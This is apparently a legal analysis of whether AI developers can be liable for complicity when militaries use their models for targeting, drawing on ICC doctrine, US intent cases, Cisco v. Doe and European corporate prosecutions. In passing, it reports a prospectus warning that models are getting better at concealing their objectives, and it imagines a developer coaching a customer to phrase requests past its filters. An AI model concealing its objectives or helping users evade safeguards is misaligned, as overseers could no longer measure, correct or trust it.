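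Winter notes that the scholar Tim McFarland has compared software developers to the men who sold Zyklon B. The comparison is weak for a developer that knows only that an army uses its model to find targets. Anyone who knew that Auschwitz was gassing prisoners knew about a crime, but selecting targets is usually lawful. To be an accomplice, the developer would have to know more about the particular targets.

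### What "purpose" means in the Rome Statute

Lawyers disagree about what the words "for the purpose of facilitating" in Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute require. The phrase probably comes from the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft code.

On the strictest reading, an accomplice must want the crime to happen. A merchant who knows that a customer will use his goods for murder, but cares only about the price, would not be guilty. Under this reading, a court that believed the stenographer but not Sehm might have had to acquit Tesch.

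A more lenient reading treats knowing help as purposeful help. Article 30, the statute's default rule, counts awareness that a result will follow as a form of intent. Article 25(3)(c) also mentions "providing the means" for a crime, which suggests that the drafters had suppliers in mind. But this reading makes the word "purpose" redundant, because Article 30 would have applied without it.

The ICC's trial judges took a middle position in *Bemba et al.*, the case about bribed witnesses. They held that an accomplice must aim to facilitate the offence, and that merely knowing the help will facilitate it is not enough. The accomplice need only know, however, that the offence itself will occur in the ordinary course of events. An engineer who adapts a targeting system so that a commander can attack a crowded market would have the required aim, even if he regretted the deaths. He probably would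 not have it if he maintained the system for the whole army and knew that this commander also used it.

Aksenova accepts that the ICC and the earlier tribunals differ over the state of mind an accomplice must have, but argues that recent ICC case law is moving towards a common standard and that the same facts may often satisfy both standards. The argument arose from a 2019 complaint to the ICC, in which several campaign groups accused officials of European arms companies of complicity in war crimes in Yemen for supplying fighter jets and other equipment to the coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The choice of reading would affect those officials because they presumably wanted the sales much more than the air strikes.

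### Knowing contributions to a group crime

A prosecutor who cannot prove purpose can try Article 25(3)(d), the provision on group crimes. It requires an intentional contribution, made either to further the group's criminal activity or purpose or with knowledge that the group intends to commit the crime.

In *Katanga*, the judges found that when the defendant helped to arm the militia fighters, he knew they intended to attack the civilians of Bogoro. Some of the fighters also raped and enslaved women, but the judges acquitted him of those crimes because the prosecution had not shown that the crimes were part of the fighters' common purpose. So knowing that a group is violent is not enough, because the judges look at each crime separately.

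Oddly, knowingly helping one murderer may be no crime at the ICC, while knowingly helping several is a crime under Article 25(3)(d). One justification is that groups are more dangerous. But groups commit most war crimes, so prosecutors could use the article to avoid the purpose requirement in nearly every case. They are limited by having to show that the group itself had a criminal purpose. An army fighting a mostly lawful war would not qualify, but a planning cell inside it that had decided to attack schools might. For the developer's staff to be liable, they would have to know about the cell's decision.

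### How American courts infer intent

American federal law usually requires an accomplice to intend the crime. Suppliers rarely admit this intent, so courts infer it from how the suppliers did business.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of conspiracy convictions against merchants who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The merchants may have known what some of the sugar was for, but prosecutors had not shown that they knew of the distillers' conspiracy, let alone joined it. Judge Learned Hand had written in the appeals court's opinion that a seller must in some sense promote the buyer's venture and "have a stake in its outcome".

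Three years later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Direct Sales*. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned the drug wholesaler that convicted doctors were buying from it, and that an average doctor needed about 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. By 1939 the company was sending John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people, at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month. The Court distinguished sugar from restricted goods such as narcotics and machine guns. It reasoned that the legal restrictions on such goods put the seller on notice, and that a jury may infer from years of excessive sales that the seller meant to cooperate.

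An AI developer has no benchmark for lawful use comparable to the 400 tablets. Even a very large number of targeting queries is consistent with a lawful campaign against a large army, so the volume of use alone is weak evidence of crime.

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal court applied the same reasoning to a service. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) recounts that he "tolerated" them as long as they paid their bills, and that he gave them no advantages over other customers. The court held that his knowledge did not make him a party to their offences. It would have been more willing to infer intent if he had charged them inflated prices, if the service had no lawful use, or if prostitutes had made up a disproportionate share of his business.

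The *Lauria* court also held that the seriousness of the crime can support the inference. An operator who knew that customers were using the service to collect ransoms or distribute heroin, and kept serving them, might be guilty on knowledge alone, as might someone who sold petrol to a customer known to be making firebombs for terrorism. Lauria escaped liability partly because prostitution was a misdemeanour. War crimes are far more serious, so the case is less reassuring for a military supplier than it first appears. However, the court was referring to suppliers with positive knowledge of the crime, and its decision does not bind federal judges because it was a state court.

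*Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) concerned a supplier that avoided finding out whether its product infringed a patent. A Hong Kong company copied a French rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check the design for patent problems without telling him it was a copy. An American customer resold the copies in the United States. The Supreme Court held the company liable for inducing patent infringement, applying the criminal-law test for wilful blindness. A person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it, so indifference to a known risk isn't enough.

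The Backpage.com prosecution shows how this works for companies with many customers. In 2018 the Justice Department seized the site, which it called the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements. Prosecutors alleged that staff had edited advertisements to remove explicit references to sex for money, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation and capped the number of reports they sent to the national centre for missing children. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.

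Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. According to the indictment, drug regulators, narcotics agents and Congress had warned the company repeatedly, and it kept shipping even after learning that the operators of some pharmacies had been convicted. UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial. The government dropped the case after four days without explanation. The judge had asked to hear from two narcotics agents who dealt regularly with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

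Just Security draws three factors from the contrast. The first is how detailed the help was. Backpage rewrote individual advertisements, while FedEx moved parcels. The second is whether the help mainly benefited criminals or all customers alike, and the third is whether the company built its business around the crime. These factors are useful, but no court has to follow them, because they come from a dropped case and from convictions under a statute that did not technically concern complicity.

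The detail of a developer's help counts strongly against it when it has a military contract, especially if it adapts the model and keeps engineers on the project. The other factors are much more favorable, because most of the targeting it helps with is presumably lawful, and selling to an army does not in itself amount to selling to war criminals. Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in August 2025 that developers who make neutral tools without criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for others' misuse of them. His speech was about digital assets, but it suggests that a federal prosecution of an AI company over targeting is unlikely for now.

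In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court declined to decide what would make a gun-shop owner an accomplice when he sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use it.

### The Florida State University shooting

In 2025 a young man killed two people at Florida State University. Sheppard reports that earlier that day the man had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there and when the student union was busiest. He had also asked about his gun and ammunition. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation and is considering whether to prosecute OpenAI or its developers.

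Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, argues that a person who gave those answers would be an accomplice to murder, but that software cannot want a crime to succeed. Prosecutors would have to look for a human with a guilty mind, and OpenAI's staff would have much the same defence as Lauria. They built the product for lawful purposes and had no stake in the shooting, even if an occasional tragedy is foreseeable. Sheppard finds this unsatisfactory and suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind, but does not settle whom the state would then punish.

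The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison with Lauria understates what he knew. Lauria knew personally which customers were prostitutes. Unless someone at OpenAI read the conversation before the shooting, nobody there had comparable knowledge, and the defence is really that no human knew. That defence would fail if a reviewer had seen the messages and understood the plan, because murder is the kind of crime for which the *Lauria* court was prepared to infer intent from knowledge. Monitoring users therefore gives a company more opportunities to prevent such crimes, but also makes it more likely that an employee will know about them.

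### A developer that cannot see

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. That is a good defence against the charge that its staff knew about a particular unlawful strike, unless their ignorance was wilful.

Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at Anthropic believed there was a high probability of crime and deliberately acted to avoid finding out. It would not be enough to show a belief that the military used Claude in targeting, which Amodei did not deny to Bloomberg and which the company's terms allowed. Anthropic's inability to see classified work does not show deliberate avoidance, because that work is secret whatever the supplier does. Emails showing that the company turned down an offer of after-strike reports because its lawyers feared what they might contain would be evidence of avoidance, but nothing like that is public. Merely failing to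 ask for reports is closer to indifference, which the Supreme Court held was not enough.

At the ICC, wilful blindness might not even count, since the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness and does not mention it.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, cleared staff may see things that they are forbidden to tell the executives who control the contract. A cleared engineer would then be in Drosihn's position, with knowledge but no power to stop the supply. If criminal law requires the same person to have both knowledge and power, classification could protect everyone at the company from liability, even if nobody planned it that way.

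### What the public record would prove

The press reports on Claude's use in Iran would be weak evidence that Claude chose any particular target, since most of them rely on anonymous sources. They are better evidence of what Anthropic's executives had been told. American courts often admit a news story to show that someone had notice of an allegation, even when they would not accept it as proof of the allegation. But the reports describe a campaign that used Claude and, separately, a strike that apparently hit a school by mistake. Charles Taylor's briefings, by contrast, covered a long series of murders and mutilations by the forces he was supplying.

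Anthropic's warnings about unreliability are more direct evidence of its state of mind. The company gave unreliability as a reason for refusing autonomous weapons, so it cannot plausibly claim it thought the model's targeting work was free of error. That would help a claimant argue that Anthropic sold a dangerous product or ignored a risk. It is much less useful for proving complicity, which still requires a guilty officer. Anthropic also warned the customer of the danger. If an officer heard that the tool was unreliable and still approved a target without checking it, that would weaken the officer's excuse and strengthen Anthropic's.

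The risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale are broader. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, they take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, which the company filed on 26 October. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, particularly if someone misused or "weaponized" it, and that the company would suffer if its safeguards failed to prevent misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic expects its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline, because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Overton (2026), in *Anthropic’s prospectus*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that the document exposes the limits of safeguards and human oversight and raises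 troubling questions about warfare.

A court would probably give the disclosures little weight as proof of complicity. Securities law requires companies to list their risks, and they have good reason to list too many because investors may sue over an omission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he thinks this one plays down the danger. The misuse that Anthropic described was mainly by criminals and authoritarian governments, not by customers using Claude within their contracts. A complicity charge also depends on what the accused knew when they gave the help, so an October filing is poor evidence of what they knew when the Iran war began in February. It would be better evidence about help given after October, and would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that it had never imagined its safeguards failing.

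The red line itself supports two opposite inferences. A company that refuses a lucrative contract term to keep its model from firing weapons by itself does not appear to want unlawful killing. But people usually forbid a use because they think it is dangerous, so the rule is also evidence that the company had considered how its model could kill the wrong people.

The red line seems to be stronger evidence against purpose than it is of awareness. Anthropic publicly explained its reasons for the red line, so the line adds little to what the company's warnings already prove about awareness. Not holding precautions against those who take them is also good policy. American federal courts generally do not let a jury treat safety improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. That rule does not cover a red line drawn in advance,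 but the same concern applies.

But a red line is evidence of a developer's attitude only toward the use it forbids. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not show what Anthropic thought about a human-approved strike on a school. In early March 2026, Anthropic described its two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas" and left operational decisions to the military. That supports its claim that it did not intend any particular strike, but it also means the company did not design the red lines to screen out unlawful strikes. OpenAI's separate ban on using its services for war crimes is more relevant, if the company tries to enforce it.

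How a company enforces its rules matters as well as what they say. Backpage had rules, but its staff used them to help advertisers disguise what they were selling, and prosecutors treated the moderation system as evidence of intent. An AI developer would give prosecutors similar evidence if it publicly prohibited illegal strikes but showed a customer how to phrase requests so that the filters missed them.

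Changes to a policy can also show what a developer knew. Bechrakis describes AI companies' guardrails as "evolving commitments subject to revision" and says that OpenAI at one point held that its systems should not directly facilitate lethal targeting, whereas its current principles do not categorically rule out targeting work. The change shows that the company thought about targeting and decided to allow some of it. That is good evidence that it knew about the use, but not that it intended a crime.

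### Supplying a customer after notice

Learning of a problem doesn't automatically make a company an accomplice, but the company can no longer claim ignorance. The new information doesn't change the company's state of mind when it gave earlier help. It matters only for what the company does next, and how much it matters depends on what the company has learned.

General criticism, such as the joint statement from the Association for Progressive Communications, does little to show that developers knew of a crime, because it put them on notice of a risk and not of a crime by a particular unit. If executives believed a credible report that a named unit was deliberately bombing schools with targets from the model, and kept supplying the unit, they could be guilty under the tribunals' standard. At the ICC, a prosecutor relying on Article 25(3)(c) would still have to show purpose, although carrying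 on without asking questions would be some evidence of it. Article 25(3)(d) might be easier to use if several officers had planned the attacks.

In the United States, Direct Sales was convicted partly because it had been warned, but FedEx was not convicted despite being warned too. The difference seems to be that Direct Sales filled orders from one doctor that were too large for legitimate use, while FedEx treated the pharmacies like its other customers. A developer that received a specific warning about one military unit and then pushed an update tailored to that unit would look more like Direct Sales.

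Ignoring warnings creates more legal risk for a company accused of causing the harm itself than for one accused of complicity. Just Security cites the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated advice to muzzle them. The state's supreme court held that a person can be guilty of murder for knowingly endangering another's life, even without wanting anyone to die. The guide suggests that a developer might face criminal charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards. If tests kept showing, or users kept reporting, that a model marked schools as targets, charging the developer with causing the harm would probably be more promising than alleging complicity, because it would not depend on proving an officer's guilt.

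Anthropic's position after the Minab school strike was unusual because the Pentagon was already trying to stop using its models. On 27 February, the day before the war, Anthropic said it had supported American forces since June 2024 and had "every intention of continuing". By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), so up to a third may still have depended on them. Anthropic would therefore have given some of its help after it had notice of the strike. But the military's preliminary finding was that the strike was a mistake, and it did not implicate Claude. To prove that Anthropic knew of a crime, a prosecutor would need evidence that somebody had attacked the school on purpose, or at least that Anthropic had learned of other attacks that were deliberate.

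## Where a developer could be sued or prosecuted

Suppose the parents of a child killed at Minab could prove that an officer had attacked the school on purpose and that people at Anthropic had known he would. They would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company or its staff, and either a law that let them sue or a prosecutor willing to bring charges. Foreigners with such claims used to turn first to the American federal courts, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of that litigation.

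### The Alien Tort Statute

They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear a civil suit by a foreigner "for a tort only, committed in violation of the law of nations". Congress passed it with foreign diplomats in mind, after an assault on a French official in Philadelphia caused a diplomatic quarrel. Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court in New York let a Paraguayan family sue a police officer over the torture and killing of their son. Later plaintiffs used it to sue companies.

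The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), in which a Mexican doctor sued over his abduction to the United States for trial and lost. The justices said that the statute gave courts jurisdiction but created no right to sue. They still left judges a narrow power to recognise new claims, provided that the rule of international law was definite and widely accepted and that allowing the suit would be prudent. The models for such claims were three offences familiar in 1789: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

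Lower courts then had to decide what an accomplice must know or intend. Talisman, a Canadian company, had a stake in oil fields in southern Sudan, where government forces killed and drove out civilians. Its consortium had improved airstrips that the air force used for bombing raids. In 2009 the appeals court in New York ruled for Talisman because an accomplice must act with the purpose of helping the abuses. The court regarded the airstrips and royalty payments as ordinary parts of the oil business that did not show such a purpose.

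The Supreme Court meanwhile ruled out claims over conduct abroad and claims against foreign companies. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six Malians said that traffickers had taken them as children to work as slaves on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. They sued two American companies that bought the cocoa and gave the farmers money and training. The Court dismissed the claims because general corporate decisions made in the United States did not tie them closely enough to the country.

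After *Nestlé*, plaintiffs' best remaining option was to sue an American company that had itself given the help from within the United States. Cisco fit that description, as would an AI developer in San Francisco.

### What Cisco allegedly built

The U.S. Supreme Court closed this route on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs were members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has persecuted since 1999, and relatives of members who had disappeared. Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out their allegations in her dissent.

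According to the complaint, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national system, called the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco campaigned for the work. Its chief executive met China's president, and the company promised in its Chinese marketing material to tailor the system to the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against the movement. In 2001, the party chose Cisco to submit designs.

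Engineers in the United States then allegedly created tools that studied patterns of Falun Gong activity online to identify individual users. Others in San Jose kept upgrading the system, and Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. Chinese officials used the stored information to find and arrest people. They also used stored information about members' families to threaten members during sessions meant to force them to renounce their beliefs.

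Some documents outside the lawsuit support parts of this account. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, described a 2008 presentation in which Cisco claimed to be able to recognise more than nine-tenths of the Falun Gong content online. In other presentations, the label for such content was "threat". Cisco has denied customising its products for repression, and no trial tested either side's version.

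If the allegations are true, Cisco adapted its product to find members of one religious group for a customer it knew was persecuting them, which is very different from supplying a general-purpose product.

### From the Ninth Circuit to the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs sued in 2011, and a California judge dismissed the case in 2014. The Ninth Circuit (2023) revived it, holding that international law clearly recognises aiding and abetting and that the allegations were enough to establish it. Under the court's standard, an accomplice had to knowingly give help that had a substantial effect on the violation. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* pointed out that the knowledge standard deepened a split with courts that required purpose, as the New York court had in *Talisman*. The Ninth Circuit also let one plaintiff, an American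 citizen, proceed with a claim against two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

The Supreme Court reversed on both statutes. It held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that suits over violations of international law always risk consequences for foreign policy, and that the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. In *Sosa*, the Court had said that a few new claims might still be proper, but in her view that class was "a null set". Without a right to sue over a violation, there could be no right to sue someone for helping with it. The ruling left open only the three old offences, none of which resembles an air strike or a surveillance programme.

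The other holding concerned the torture statute, which allows a suit against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Eight justices agreed that the word does not cover people who merely help the torturer. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan accepted that result but not all of the majority's reasoning, and only Sotomayor would have allowed the claim.

In her dissent on the Alien Tort Statute, which Jackson and Kagan joined, Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She doubted that the suit would damage relations with China, because Congress and several administrations had already publicly condemned the persecution, and China had not objected to the case, though it had objected to an earlier one. She thought judges should weigh foreign policy in each case instead of refusing every case in advance. That seems right as policy, because some suits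 embarrass the government more than others. The majority's stronger argument is that Congress could write the rule, as it did for torture.

The case reached the Court on a motion to dismiss, before anyone had heard evidence, so the justices had to assume the allegations were true and made no finding about what Cisco did. They also did not decide whether aiding and abetting requires purpose or only knowledge. Cisco did not dispute before them that international law recognises aiding and abetting.

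For AI developers, the ruling makes the details of a usage policy irrelevant to this kind of claim. A developer that built a tool to hunt a religious minority would now have the same defense to a suit under the Alien Tort Statute as one that refused. Iranian parents, the kind of plaintiffs the statute once served, can't use it. The torture statute would not have helped them anyway, because it covers only acts under the authority of a *foreign* state.

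David Scheffer, the first US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The title of his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), suggests that American companies may now help repression abroad, which somewhat overstates the change. Few plaintiffs ever won. A study cited in the dissent found that 52 of the 300 suits brought under the statute up to 2022 succeeded. Companies feared the cost of a settlement more than losing in court. In a note to clients, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, the law firm White & Case expects that settlements may now become rarer.

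### Civil claims that remain

Congress has created a right to sue accomplices in at least one relevant field, international terrorism. The Antiterrorism Act, the statute at issue in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, allows injured Americans to claim damages from anyone who knowingly gave substantial help. An accomplice is liable only if an organisation that the US government has designated as terrorist committed, planned or authorised the attack. The statute also excludes injuries from acts of war. It could therefore apply to a developer whose model helped a group such as the Islamic State, but not to one whose model helped the US Air Force.

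The Act could matter more for sales abroad. The United States has designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard, part of the country's armed forces, as a foreign terrorist organization, so the Act can apply to a supplier even when it works for an official military.

A plaintiff can also sue under ordinary state or foreign law, without relying on the Alien Tort Statute. In October 2025 a federal jury in Manhattan found the French bank BNP Paribas liable under Swiss law to three Sudanese refugees and awarded them more than $20 million. The bank had given Sudan's government access to dollars while that government's soldiers and militias were murdering and expelling civilians. Swiss law applied because the bank had run much of this business from Geneva. The bank had pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions.

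The Swiss standard is much easier to meet than the American criminal one. It makes an accomplice liable along with the perpetrator if the accomplice knew or should have known that it was contributing to a wrong. The bank said it would appeal, so the verdict may be overturned, but it shows that foreign victims can still bring some civil claims after *Cisco*.

A claim against an American developer would be harder. A California judge would probably have to apply either Californian law or the law of the place where the victims died, and neither would bring in the Swiss rule. BNP Paribas had also served an unusually bad government. The United States had accused Sudan of genocide and imposed the sanctions that the bank broke, so a verdict against the bank did not contradict American policy, as a verdict over a strike in Iran would.

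An American wrongly arrested on a model's suggestion would avoid most of these problems. He could sue the developer for negligence at home, but he would still have to prove that the model, not the officer, caused the mistake.

### Suits over military operations

Courts often refuse to judge military and foreign policy. In 2003 an Israeli army bulldozer made by Caterpillar killed Rachel Corrie, a 23-year-old American protester, in Gaza. Her parents sued the company together with Palestinian families whose relatives had been killed or injured when the army demolished their homes. They argued that Caterpillar kept selling the bulldozers despite knowing how the army used them.

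The Ninth Circuit dismissed *Corrie v. Caterpillar* in 2007 under the political question doctrine, which bars courts from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. The US government had paid for the bulldozers as military aid to Israel, and the court reasoned that holding Caterpillar liable would have meant condemning the government's decision to pay for them.

The argument is stronger when the customer is the Pentagon. In 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Clinton linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. Its owners said it made only medicine and sued the government. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide the case, holding that judges could not rule on whether the factory had been a proper target. A court would refuse to decide a complicity claim against a developer for the same reason, since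 the claim cannot succeed unless the court first finds that the strike was wrongful.

*Corrie* gives less protection to a developer that sells directly to a foreign army. If the US government neither paid for the product nor approved the sale, the court may have no US government decision to condemn.

Claims that the product was defective do not require a court to find that an officer did wrong, but the closest precedent suggests they may still fail. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system, which they said was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case. The government is immune from claims arising from combat, and the court extended that protection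 to its suppliers, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in wartime.

The facts of *Koohi* closely resemble those of a case involving a decision-support system. Software presented information, people under pressure reached the wrong conclusion, and Iranian civilians died. If courts followed *Koohi*, the families from Minab could not recover damages from an AI developer even if they proved that its model had a serious fault.

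Suppliers have another defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a defective design if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

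A language model fits these conditions badly. The Pentagon can specify where Claude runs and which documents it may read, but nobody can write a precise specification for how Claude will judge a satellite image. Anthropic also made most of the relevant choices in training. The company comes closer to meeting the last condition because it warned that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

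These protections have limits. In November 2024 a Virginia jury ordered CACI, whose interrogators had worked at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, to pay $42 million to three former detainees. The courts had refused to let the company share the government's immunity. But the detainees had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, and *Cisco* would now bar the same suit.

Even a claim that got past every defence would need evidence. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep classified material out of court, and would likely do so for target files, prompts and logs from a classified network.

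### The War Crimes Act

American prosecutors can use the War Crimes Act of 1996 without relying on the Alien Tort Statute. The Act makes certain violations of the laws of war a federal crime, and it applies when the offender is American, wherever the crime took place. Since an amendment in January 2023, it also applies to foreigners who are later found in the United States. Under the general federal law on accomplices, prosecutors could charge a developer's staff with aiding a war crime if they could prove that the staff intended the crime to succeed.

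The Act is narrower than the Rome Statute. It lists particular crimes, and for several of them it expressly excludes "collateral damage" and deaths that result from a lawful attack. An officer who mistakes a school for a barracks probably would not have committed an offence under it.

A greater obstacle is that the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It brought its first charges under the Act only in December 2023, against four men fighting for Russia whom it accused of torturing an American in Ukraine. To convict a developer over the war in Iran, its lawyers would have to argue that American officers committed war crimes. An administration is unlikely to argue that about its own war. A later administration could prosecute, since there is no time limit when the victims have died, but the outgoing president could first pardon everyone involved.

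### The International Criminal Court

The ICC can try only individuals. France proposed giving it jurisdiction over companies when governments negotiated the Rome Statute in 1998, but the proposal failed. Prosecutors could therefore charge an executive or engineer at Anthropic, OpenAI or Palantir, but not the company itself.

The court usually has jurisdiction only if the crime took place in a state that has accepted the court or the accused is a national of such a state. The United States and Iran have not joined, so an American executive who helped with a crime at Minab would normally be outside its jurisdiction.

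There are three exceptions. First, the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court, as it did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but the United States would veto a referral aimed at its own forces. Second, Iran could make a declaration accepting jurisdiction over past events, but this would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, which is probably a strong reason for them not to make one. Third, the court can prosecute nationals of countries that are parties, such as Britain, Canada and Germany, so a British engineer at an American AI company could face charges over a strike in Iran even though the chief executive could not. The 2019 complaint about arms for the war in Yemen also relied on nationality, because Yemen is not a party and the accused officials were mainly European.

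Palestine joined the International Criminal Court in 2015, and the court's judges have accepted that its jurisdiction covers crimes committed in Gaza. An American developer whose model helped select unlawful targets there would fall within that jurisdiction, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer acted with the purpose of assisting the crime or knowingly contributed to a crime committed by a group.

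The court would also need custody of the accused. It has no police, and the United States, which imposed sanctions on the court's judges and prosecutors in 2025, would not surrender anyone. The court leaves a case to national authorities that are genuinely investigating it, and it concentrates on the people most responsible for grave crimes, so a software supplier would be an unusual defendant.

### Lafarge and the limits of a business motive

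European prosecutors have been much more willing to pursue companies. The case that has gone furthest is against Lafarge, a French cement maker that kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the company of financing terrorism. The court found that Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary had been used to pay nearly €5.6 million to the Islamic State, other jihadist groups and intermediaries in 2013 and 2014, according to ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026). Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, was sentenced to six years in prison and began serving them immediately. His deputy, Christian Herrault, was sentenced to five.

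The fine for financing terrorism was only €1.125 million, the legal maximum. The court added a joint fine of €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. All the defendants appealed on 28 April.

The mental element of the offence was knowledge of where the money was going. The judges held that Lafarge did not have to share the groups' ideology or want them to spend the money on an attack, and that no attack had to follow. They inferred knowledge from internal documents and press coverage of atrocities in Syria, and treated the use of intermediaries and disguised payments as further evidence. Gide's *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), a commentary by a French law firm that advises businesses, objects that this reduces the mental element to nothing. The objection is too strong, because prosecutors still had to prove that the company knew whom it was paying. The offence is still easier to prove than complicity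 in a killing.

Laws against financing terrorism are also a poor model for charging an AI developer, because they make the financing itself a crime, and no law does the same for simply supplying an army that might misuse the product.

In the more relevant case against Lafarge, the company is still under investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity, as JusticeInfo's *War and business* reported after the verdict. In 2021, at an earlier stage of that investigation, France's highest criminal court held that a company can be complicit even if it acted only to keep its business going. Knowingly paying several million dollars to an organisation whose purpose was exclusively criminal was enough. This rejects the merchant's defence that he cared only about the price. But the words "exclusively criminal" limit the ruling's reach, because even a military that commits war crimes usually has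 lawful purposes as well.

The April judgment also rejected the argument that French intelligence services had been involved, on the ground that Lafarge could have left Syria. Encouragement from its own government might therefore not excuse a developer that supplied a foreign force. But the court refused compensation to Lafarge's former employees, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict*, because individuals cannot be victims of terrorism financing.

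### The Lundin trial

In Sweden, prosecutors have charged Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, former executives of the oil company Lundin, with complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. The company was exploring for oil in the same region as Talisman. Prosecutors allege that the two men asked Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security around the drilling sites, although they understood that the army and allied militias would have to seize the area by force. Attacks on civilians followed. Both men deny the charge.

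The alleged help consisted only of a request and the business relationship behind it, not money or a weapon. Prosecutors say the men understood that the forces were fighting unlawfully, or at least were indifferent to that risk. Swedish law counts such indifference as intent if the accused saw the risk and would have gone ahead even if they had been certain of the result. This standard is lower than both purpose and the American test for wilful blindness.

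If the court accepts the theory, a developer that saw a serious risk of unlawful strikes and carried on anyway would face more legal risk in Stockholm than in San Francisco. Its red lines and public warnings might then help show that it was not indifferent, at least to the uses they covered.

Stockholms tingsrätt has postponed its verdict from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because the judges had not finished writing it, according to the court's notice, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). Per E Samuelson, one of the defence lawyers, called anything other than a full acquittal "unthinkable" (Johansson, 2026, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, in Swedish).

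Sweden's jurisdiction over events in Sudan was disputed, especially for Schneiter, who is Swiss and lives outside Sweden, but the Swedish Supreme Court allowed his trial in 2022. Santio Daniel, a lawyer cited in *Lundin Oil Case* (Chang, 2026), attributes the jurisdiction to the gravity of the alleged crimes and their link to Sweden. A similar case against an American developer would need a comparable link, such as a Swedish office that had worked on the system.

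Few prosecutors could afford a case like the Lundin trial, which Andersen (2026), in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet*, describes as the most extensive criminal trial in Swedish history. The proceedings have run since 2014, and the defence submitted a bill of up to 800 million kronor. The verdict will come more than twenty years after the events. In that time, an AI company might have replaced its models many times and lost most of the staff who remembered the old ones.

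### Amesys and Nexa

The facts of the French cases against Amesys and Nexa are the closest to AI, because both cases concern software that finds people. Amesys sold an internet surveillance system called Eagle to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. After journalists found evidence of its use in Tripoli in 2011, two human rights groups filed a complaint. Libyans later testified that interrogators had confronted them with their own intercepted messages. Nexa, a successor business run by some of the same people, sold a later version to Egypt.

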